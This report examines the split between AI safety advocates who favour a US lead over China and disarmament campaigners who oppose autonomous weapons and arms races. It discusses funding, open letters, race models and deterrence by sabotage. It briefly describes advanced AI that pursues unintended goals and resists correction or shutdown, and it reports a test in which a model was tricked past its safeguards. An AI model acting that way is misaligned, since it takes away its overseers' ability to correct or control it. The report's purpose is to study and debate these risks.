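# National-security hawks in AI safety and disarmament advocates' opposition to arms races

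## Who are the AI safety community and the humanitarian disarmament movement?

The AI safety community and the humanitarian disarmament movement both want to stop artificial intelligence (AI) from doing grave harm. The AI safety community includes researchers, funders, companies and campaigners who worry mainly about catastrophe from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. The humanitarian disarmament movement seeks to ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people, mainly through treaties, and since 2012 some of its organisations have campaigned against weapons that choose their own targets. Members of both groups have signed the same open letters, but the groups disagree about arms races. Many people in AI safety want the United States to reach and keep a clear advantage over China in advanced AI, so they support some defence work by AI companies and limits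 on chip sales. Disarmament campaigners oppose arms races whichever country is ahead.

In an arms race, rival states build up weapons, or technology with military uses, in response to each other. Scholars of international relations often explain such races by the security dilemma. Suppose a state builds missile defences purely to protect itself. Its neighbour can see the defences but not the intention behind them, so it buys more missiles in case the builder now feels free to attack. The builder takes the new missiles as proof that it was right to worry, and builds more. Both have spent a great deal and neither is safer. The dilemma does not explain every race, though. If the neighbour really does plan to attack, arming against it is prudent. Part of the disagreement described in this report is about which of these cases applies to the United States and China.

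### The AI safety community

People in AI safety worry most about systems more capable than those now in use, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Somebody could misuse such a system, for instance to design a pathogen or cripple a power grid. The system could also cause harm that nobody intended. Developers train their models instead of writing out every rule of behaviour, so they may end up with a system whose goals differ from the ones they intended, and if it is capable enough they may be unable to correct it or switch it off. The field calls this "loss of control", and in the worst scenarios it leads to human extinction.

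Many people in the AI safety community help to build the technology they fear. Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, employ many of its researchers. Others work at universities and nonprofits, including the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on extreme risks from technology since 2014, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Many members of the community came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

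A few technology fortunes supply most of the philanthropic money. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, puts its AI safety giving at $400 million in 2025, with a forecast of $1 billion for 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed about $60 million in 2025 and may reach $350 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025, and the bulletin's estimate for 2026 is $250 million. The bulletin's entries total roughly $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of them are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another. However, Coefficient Giving's own staff also expect its figure to be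 about $1 billion, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from 2026.

This money mostly buys expertise. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for work on policy, law, international coordination and the technical side of regulation. Think tanks can receive far more. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records a grant of $11.5 million over two years to an organisation that studies AI standards, international governance and "compute governance", which means steering AI through the chips and data centres it needs. The recruiting post also lists projects that need founders, including a scorecard for AI companies, more outside auditors, and technology for checking whether parties to an agreement comply. The community usually gains influence through well-placed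 readers, such as officials in Washington or executives who set company safety policy, and much less through mass membership.

Such readers can, for example, enact export controls, which require firms to get government permission to sell certain goods or know-how abroad. The United States applies these controls to advanced AI chips bound for China. They are a form of technology denial because they restrict a rival's access without its consent. In negotiated arms control, by contrast, rivals agree to limits on themselves, usually with some means of checking compliance.

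The AI safety community's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, has long been comfortable with the language of national security. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* takes as its model for successful technology governance the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. It quotes Joe Biden's description of the programme as "the most cost-effective national security expenditure in American history". The precedent is more ambiguous than it may look, because although Nunn–Lugar was a security programme, it got rid of weapons, with the consent of the states that held them.

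### The humanitarian disarmament movement

Humanitarian disarmament focuses on the harm weapons do to people and their environment, much more than on the balance of power between states. The movement aims to "prevent and remediate arms-inflicted human suffering and environmental harm", according to its shared website, which also hosts *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026), a roundup of recent meetings. The site covers issues including landmines, cluster munitions, the arms trade, explosive weapons in populated areas and nuclear weapons. Each major campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs). ICAN, the campaign against nuclear weapons, had 731 partner organisations in 113 countries in 2025.

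NGOs formed Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that works on autonomous weapons, in October 2012. By the end of 2025, it had 301 members in 76 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021 and still sits on the steering committee, alongside Amnesty International, the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the British weapons-policy group Article 36 and several others. These campaigns are closely related. According to the staff biographies in Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, two senior staff worked on ICAN's campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the executive director came from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war.

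An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who fit a preset description would qualify, but a remotely piloted drone would not, because a person chooses the target. Governments have yet to agree on a legal definition, and some weapons are hard to classify, such as a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. Autonomous weapons don't require AGI, and a cheap drone with basic image recognition could qualify. This is one reason the two communities can have quite different machines in mind when they talk about "dangerous AI".

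Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists legal, ethical, accountability and security concerns about these weapons. If a machine kills the wrong person, for example, it is unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer should be held accountable. Another objection would apply even if the weapons were perfectly accurate. Elizabeth Minor, head of policy at Stop Killer Robots, said in a press release from the campaign (2026) that any weapon "that reduces a person to a data point for killing is unacceptable". She added that battlefield technology is often later used in policing and border control.

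They want a legal standard of meaningful human control, under which a person understands and decides each use of force. The word "meaningful" matters because an officer who spends only a few seconds approving each name on a computer's list of targets is formally in charge, yet exercises little of the judgement that campaigners want to protect. In 2025 Stop Killer Robots widened its work to include AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems, where a person may still formally make the final decision.

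The campaign has far less money than its counterparts in AI safety. Its Swiss association, which began operating in August 2025, reported income of about 1.2 million Swiss francs by the end of that year. Most of this came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, an umbrella body that manages giving for other donors, and the city and canton of Geneva also contribute. At that pace, a full year's income would be about 3 million francs, well under one per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026. This comparison overstates the gap a little, because Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and other campaign members have their own budgets.

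The coalition has wide reach. It brings campaigners from many countries to UN meetings, where they address diplomats directly. Its members persuaded 41 parliamentarians in eight countries to sign a pledge of support in 2025, and it has begun to court investors. In December 2025, 164 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Such resolutions are not binding, but they add to the stigma that campaigners hope will make the weapons embarrassing to own, even for governments that never sign a treaty.

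### The CCW and the treaties made outside it

Most of the diplomacy takes place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty to which states have so far added five protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (Associated Press in ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Autonomous weapons have been on the agenda for more than a decade, and in November 2026 the parties agreed only to develop an "instrument" whose legal status is unsettled (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

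The case for consensus is that military powers are more likely to join a forum in which nobody can outvote them, and a rule they have accepted restrains the armies that matter most. Consensus worked in 1995, when the CCW's parties pre-emptively banned blinding laser weapons. The drawback is that a government with an interest in a weapon can delay everyone else for years.

Campaigners have twice bypassed the CCW to get a weapon banned. When its parties failed to ban antipersonnel landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere, and the Mine Ban Treaty followed in 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area and leave unexploded ones that civilians later find. The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008. Coalitions of NGOs campaigned for both treaties, with Human Rights Watch prominent in each, and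 many of the same organisations now run Stop Killer Robots.

The United States, Russia and China joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munition convention. Campaigners see the two treaties as evidence that a ban can be created without the great powers and still shape what armies and manufacturers consider acceptable. A sceptic would reply that the treaties bind only the states that join, and only while those states feel secure. Lithuania left the cluster munition convention in 2025, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

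### The letters of 2015 and 2017 and the pledge of 2018

For a few years, prominent people in AI safety campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons too. The main link between the two movements was the Future of Life Institute, which released its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. The signatories argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Their main reason was that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no expensive or rare materials, so armies would mass-produce them and terrorists and warlords would get them on the black market. The signatories also feared a public backlash against their own field. They called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which was the disarmament campaigners' own standard.

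Central figures in AI safety signed the 2015 letter urging the UN to ban autonomous weapons. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) lists its co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price among the signatories, along with its advisers Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed. Stop Killer Robots (2015) welcomed the letter the day it appeared.

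Two years later the AI researcher Toby Walsh organised a second letter, from company founders to the CCW. It represented nearly 100 companies from 26 countries, according to *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017). Musk signed as a founder of Tesla, SpaceX and OpenAI, and Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman signed for DeepMind. The letter came out on the day formal UN talks had been due to begin, but the talks had been delayed because a few states had not paid their fees. Within days the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cited the letter in a speech to diplomats (Human Rights Watch, 2017).

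The 2018 pledge went further because its signatories committed themselves to take no part in designing, building, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone who did. Conn (2018) reports in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. The Next Web (2018) lists all three of DeepMind's co-founders among the individual signatories, and Australian Defence Magazine's *Global tech leaders in pledge against autonomous weapons* also lists Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google AI.

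That list supports only limited conclusions. The pledge had no enforcement mechanism, and the Future of Life Institute's definition excluded drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. A company could therefore sign and still do a good deal of military business without breaking the pledge. All three texts dealt with weapons and did not cover AGI or chip exports. Anthropic, now central to the argument over AI and defence, did not yet exist.

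### What they disagree about

Supporters of a US lead generally assume that somebody will build very powerful AI, and ask who will be ahead when that happens. They hope that a careful leader would be far enough ahead of its rivals to slow down and test its systems. Disarmament campaigners ask whether anyone should build or use the technology at all. For them, a lead does not answer that question, because it is equally wrong for a machine to select a human being to kill whichever country uses it.

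One person can hold both positions, and might want to keep advanced chips out of China and also want a treaty against autonomous weapons. The positions conflict when the lead is military, or when a government refuses a treaty by arguing that its rival would cheat.

Both communities are divided. The Future of Life Institute belongs to the AI safety community and rejects the race outright. Its 2025 statement in *All Open Letters* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe. In the disarmament movement, Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, which would ban systems that target people and set rules for others, so some would stay legal. The governments that support a treaty are even more varied. Meyer (2018), in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to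 Never, Ever Help Anyone*, listed 26 countries that endorsed a ban at the time, including two with nuclear weapons, China and Pakistan.

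## Why do some AI safety advocates want the United States to stay ahead?

The case for a US lead has four premises. Advanced AI may give whoever controls it decisive military power. An authoritarian state that got this power first would use it worse than a democracy would. A country needs a wide lead to be able to slow down and make its systems safe without being overtaken. The United States can keep such a lead by denying China advanced chips and guarding its own companies' secrets. Many people in Washington accept most of this simply because they want to beat China, but the premise about slowing down makes it an AI safety argument.

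Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who oppose racing, present the strategic logic behind it as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries in *Against racing to AGI*. If neither country races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. The numbers only rank the outcomes, but the conclusion depends on that ranking. If a lone racer might well lose control of its own AI, its payoff could drop below 3, and each country would then prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

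### From a lead in AI to military power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, made the military case for a US lead in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. Lawfare reported that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. His chapter "The free world must prevail" uses the Gulf War of 1991 to argue that a technological lead can decide a war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The US-led coalition had similar numbers but weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks.

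Aschenbrenner supposes that a billion automated scientists could do decades of military research in a few years. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence would then matter as much as the coalition's lead of decades did. If AI progress sped up sharply, a few months might be enough. He thinks even nuclear weapons would not protect the side that was behind, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles.

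The Gulf War is good evidence about the effect of a decades-long gap between weapons already in the field. It is much weaker evidence that a lead of a year or two in AI models would produce such a gap between armies, since a country would still have to test the new weapons, manufacture them and train people to use them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept that AI could produce a "superweapon", but note that Britain introduced the tank and Germany made better use of it in the next war. Aschenbrenner argues that robot factories would remove the bottleneck. Perhaps they would, but China is already very strong in manufacturing.

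The argument requires only a serious chance that AI will bring decisive power, so people can accept it despite considerable doubt. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, isn't sure that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume it couldn't. He has also come to expect faster change. In 2024 he expected AI's help in building better AI to matter less than many people imagine, but by 2026 he was warning of a "runaway advantage" for whoever leads.

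Amodei and Aschenbrenner both fear China in particular. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, some of whom might refuse an order. A regime that could rely on robots and automated surveillance instead might never fall. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first on his list of dangerous actors because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Aschenbrenner does not claim to know which values are right, and he also wants free societies to win because they can discover and correct their mistakes.

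### Amodei's entente strategy

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* contains the best-known version of the US lead strategy. He calls it the "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use its lead to build "robust military superiority". It would also offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and would eventually be better off giving up the contest. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had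 when the Soviet Union collapsed. The physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent opponent of racing, calls the plan fundamentally flawed in *The AGI Entente Delusion*.

Amodei's first argument for keeping democracies ahead has little to do with safety. He wants them ahead so that autocracies can't overpower them, and so that democracies can prevent human rights abuses within authoritarian countries. He makes the safety argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay from January 2026, where he admits that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian states. He thinks a general halt is impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, and nobody could make them stop. He instead proposes denying autocracies chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, so that democracies could use the extra time to develop AI more carefully and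 still win comfortably.

This plan depends on timing. Amodei thinks that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will very probably arrive within those years. If powerful AI takes much longer, China may have its own chips by the time the buffer is most useful.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* estimated that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, compared with "at least several months" at the time of writing. The company warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of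 overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Those differences are large, but Anthropic competes with these companies, and the test measured resistance to misuse, not the ability to keep control of a superintelligence.

### How a lead could buy time for safety

In 2024, Aschenbrenner had made the same argument about time. He expects that developers may need to pause for, say, six months during a period of very rapid progress, or divert much of their computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. He thinks a country with a two-year lead could use part of it to do this, but one with a two-month lead would almost certainly press on.

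A mathematical model of this trade-off is more than a decade old. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model, which *AI & Society* published in 2016, uses these quantities:

- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, ability matters more than cutting corners.
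- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, also from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

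Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the gap between the best team and the runner-up. The best team always wins, and its level of safety is

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore has no reason to try to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety level within that limit.

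If two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5, the lead is 0.2. The leader's safety is then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The table shows what happens when the lead or the enmity changes.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0% |

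Doubling the lead cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Doubling the enmity as well puts it straight back to 60%.

The model's risk, averaged over every possible lead, is 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] when *µ* is no greater than *e*. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If the two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the risk falls to 50%. This last result surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. It suggests that spying on a rival's progress could make a race more dangerous.

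Enmity is the variable that most complicates the US lead strategy. The paper gives every team the same *e*, but the calculation above uses only the runner-up's. For the United States and China, this means that China's fear of an American victory limits how careful the Americans can be without risking their lead. Chip controls may widen the lead, but if they increase that fear in the same proportion, they add no safety. The entente's promise of military superiority seems likely to increase China's fear, while its offer to share the benefits might reduce it.

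The model's favourable result also assumes that the leader gains nothing by finishing early and fully understands the danger, so it uses its whole lead for safety work. But real companies earn money by finishing early, and they disagree about the danger.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, is often grouped with the writings of Amodei and Aschenbrenner, but it rejects a bid for dominance. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival would endanger everyone if it lost control and could dominate everyone else if it kept control.

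Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state could start by spying on a rival, then use hackers or insiders to secretly spoil a training run. It might then openly launch cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. The threat of sabotage should make every state hesitate to bid for a monopoly, and might persuade rivals to accept inspections. To keep a crisis from spreading, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree on what each step means and build large data centres far from cities.

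*Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses three alternatives. A hands-off policy would let dangerous capabilities reach anyone. A voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would prohibit and nobody could verify compliance. A US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be visible from space and would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage, a very large lead may be dangerous to hold. Anthropic, by contrast, hopes that an "overwhelming" American advantage would deter aggression. MAIM has a weakness too, because a breakthrough inside a data centre, unlike a missile launch, may leave little trace. Governments would also have to agree on which projects count as destabilising, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting these thresholds among the problems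 with no tidy technical solution.

The paper still recommends some competitive measures. These include making advanced chips at home, because the West depends on Taiwan for them, and easing immigration for AI scientists. It also supports export controls, but mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small "pariah states".

### What safety rules and chip sales would cost

Supporters of a US lead also have to answer people who share their fear of China and conclude that America can't risk safety rules. Scott Alexander, an influential blogger in AI safety circles, responded to this objection in 2025 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute (the total power of its AI chips) as China, which he converts into a lead of one to two years.

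He then estimates the cost of the rules under debate at the time, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mostly require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, test their models for dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers. Based on the budgets of two nonprofits that run such tests, he guesses that a company might spend $25 million to comply. He estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the direct cost of compliance is about 0.1% of the training cost. People at AI companies told him that staffing, complexity and delay would raise this to 1%. Adding another 1% for the next round of rules, he calculates that a tenfold advantage would shrink to about 9.8-fold.

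Selling chips would do far more damage. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, for how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed the sales Nvidia was lobbying for.

His conversion allows a comparison of these effects in units of time. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of 12 to 24 months, the safety rules would shorten the lead by three to six days. A fall in the compute advantage from tenfold to twofold would shorten it by roughly 8 to 17 months, if the fall lasted long enough to show up in each country's total stock of chips.

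Rohit Krishnan replied to Alexander in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on his blog Strange Loop Canon, accepting most of his points but rejecting his conclusion. Krishnan mainly objects that rules slow an organisation in ways that don't appear in its budget. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in its legal department, but he believes they strain the business far more than that share suggests. He also doubts Alexander's assumption that China will remain uninterested in superintelligence, because DeepSeek's founder already believes in it and Beijing can redirect money very quickly.

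Krishnan's larger point is that the answer depends on which future one assumes. He lists five uncertainties, including how fast AI improves and how soon China catches up. Giving each four possible values produces 1,024 combinations, and Alexander's conclusion holds in only some of them. Krishnan doesn't estimate the hidden drag, and his Facebook example rests more on intuition than measurement. But he is right that Alexander counts the costs that are easiest to count. The two barely disagree on chips, since Krishnan thinks embargoes are "probably good" even though they help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

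Alexander's figures are a good reason to pass modest rules now, since testing and disclosure may delay development by only days. But the figures don't cover the kind of safety that Aschenbrenner has in mind. A six-month pause would use up between a quarter and a half of a lead of one to two years, and the figures don't show whether the United States could safely stop at a critical moment.

### Slowing China, outbuilding China and arming the US military

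People often call all of these writers hawks, but they recommend different policies, and it is possible to support one without the others.

Slowing China means restricting its access to chips, chip-making tools and American companies' secrets. Amodei compares chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Aschenbrenner worries more about theft. In 2024 he thought American companies guarded their work so badly that China could steal the key algorithms. Restricting China's access doesn't require the United States to go any faster, and in his 2026 essay Amodei presents it as a way to let the United States go slower. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count him among the race's advocates, but he fits awkwardly there because they define a racer as avoiding rules that would slow its own frontier development, and Amodei asks for some.

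Outbuilding China means more data centres, power stations and chip factories at home, and more customers for American AI abroad. Aschenbrenner stresses electricity, because in a decade China has built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. A person can favour this expansion while opposing limits on chip sales. Alexander's example is David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who fought safety rules and tried to loosen the chip controls.

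Some advocates also support arming the US military. Amodei says Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies because democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. Hendrycks and colleagues want secure supplies of drones and more AI in military command and in cyberattacks. Alexander's essay does not argue for defence contracts, and someone could consistently support chip controls but refuse to work for the Pentagon.

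This military policy is the one that conflicts most directly with humanitarian disarmament. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that an officer supervising AI might just click "accept, accept, accept". They want severe or escalatory attacks to require human approval, but suggest that approval of every smaller engagement may matter less. Campaigners define meaningful human control as applying to each use of force, including small ones.

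### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

There is some evidence that companies hold back when they are ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, only to selected partners. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 that June because of government concerns. Both companies accepted a delay while American models were ahead of Chinese ones. But delaying the release of a finished model is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying the development of the next one, and OpenAI did so under government pressure.

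The scenario Anthropic hopes for is less encouraging. In it, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". If a country were using its lead to make time for safety work, the lead would normally shrink, unless its rival was slowing down even more. The paper recommends tighter controls on chips, action against companies that copy American models, and support for AI exports. It does not specify how large a lead American developers should have before they slow down. Elsewhere, Anthropic does support domestic regulation, but Amodei complains that policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals because there is so much money to be made.

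A national lead also does little to reduce competition between companies in the same country. In the race model, the gap that matters is between the top two teams, which may both be American. Amodei proposes a common legal framework for companies within democracies. Without one, OpenAI and Anthropic could be two years ahead of China and still cut corners to beat each other.

Many safety researchers think they need very capable models to learn how to control them, so the most useful pause would come late, when such models exist. By then, the temptation to continue would be strongest because the prize would be close. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting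 the atmosphere at three in a million.

Aschenbrenner expected governments to take the danger more seriously as AI improved. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks Aschenbrenner's predictions and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Washington loosened some export controls and made commercial deals where Aschenbrenner had expected a security response. The race model gives good reason to believe that a leader can use its lead to improve safety, but the record so far gives much less reason to think that it will, at least without rules that bind it before the critical moment.

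### Would the leader use its power well?

If someone is bound to gain decisive power, supporters of a US lead need only believe that a democracy would be less dangerous with it than the Chinese Communist Party, not that the United States would be a wise or gentle hegemon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the premise that someone is bound to gain such power. They argue that a country's own racing makes its rivals more likely to race, and that rivals who expect to lose have a motive for preventive war unless the leader can credibly promise not to dominate them. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that Aschenbrenner's story of national peril helps to create the dangerous world it describes.

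Democracies may also misuse AI, which weakens the comparison between governments. Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second on his list of dangers, ahead of AI companies. A would-be tyrant in a democracy normally needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, but a drone army might need only a handful of operators. He notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, and he would therefore forbid governments to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda. He is more permissive about fully autonomous weapons, which he thinks have legitimate uses in defending democracies. He still asks for great caution and strong oversight, and he would treat some offensive uses as crimes against humanity.

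These limits would have to bind the government that the strategy strengthens. Aschenbrenner argues for free societies because they can correct their mistakes. That is also a reason not to let anyone hold power that nobody else can check, as an American president with sole control of superintelligence would.

The entente was also supposed to share its benefits. The Trump administration has built something like the supply-chain half of the entente. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve 'Pax Silica' Through AI* describes a US-led coalition with Israel, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom to protect the supply of silicon, from minerals to data centres. Allies have had more difficulty getting access to the best models. In July 2026, according to Axios, the European Commission was still asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, and an EU delegation was in the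 United States to settle how often the two sides would meet about AI.

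## Why do disarmament groups oppose arms races whoever is ahead?

Disarmament groups oppose AI arms races because most of the harm they expect would happen whoever was ahead. They argue that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, that weapons which spare the user's own soldiers make war more likely, and that armies test these weapons in poorer countries. They also say that companies profit from the weapons and so push for more of them, and that one state's lead gives its rivals a reason to arm. Someone who favours a US lead could accept all of this and still argue that a Chinese lead would be worse. Disarmament groups write little about that comparison because they want neither country to have the weapons.

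### PAX's warning in 2019

The Dutch peace organisation PAX warned about an AI race more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *State of AI*, Slijper, Beck and Kayser (2019) reviewed the military AI programmes of the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and South Korea. They saw "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race", according to Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race*. In the American documents they quote, the government is reacting to its rivals. A White House memo in July 2018 called for investment to keep military superiority because adversaries were exploiting new technologies. Two months later the Pentagon pledged $2 billion over five years for AI research.

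PAX worried most that states anxious to stay ahead would field autonomous systems before anyone had thought through the long-term effects, and that the human role in an attack would shrink a little with each upgrade. It was also unclear how two sides' autonomous weapons would react to each other, so a war might start by accident or escalate very fast. C4ISRNET's *We are on the verge of a no-win AI arms race* summarises the report as saying that a country would gain only a brief and limited advantage. Huang's *US-China AI race to develop killer robots risks catastrophe, warn peace campaigners* quotes PAX's verdict that a race is "more likely to be a no-win situation". PAX wanted governments to ask how to prevent the race instead of how to win it.

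PAX's claim that any advantage would be brief contradicts Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could decide a war. But PAX was writing about drones, tanks and ships, which rivals can usually match in time, so its claim might not hold for superintelligence, which nobody has yet built.

The arms race now appears to be real. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force, as Peter Quaranto notes in an essay for the Kroc Institute, a peace-studies centre at the University of Notre Dame. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* attributes the faster development and use of these weapons to an arms race.

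### WILPF's case against all military AI

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) has opposed war since its founding in 1915, and it goes much further than PAX. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, especially on uses other than autonomous weapons. Ray Acheson's reply for WILPF, *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opposes every military use of AI, which would include surveillance and supply-chain management as well as targeting.

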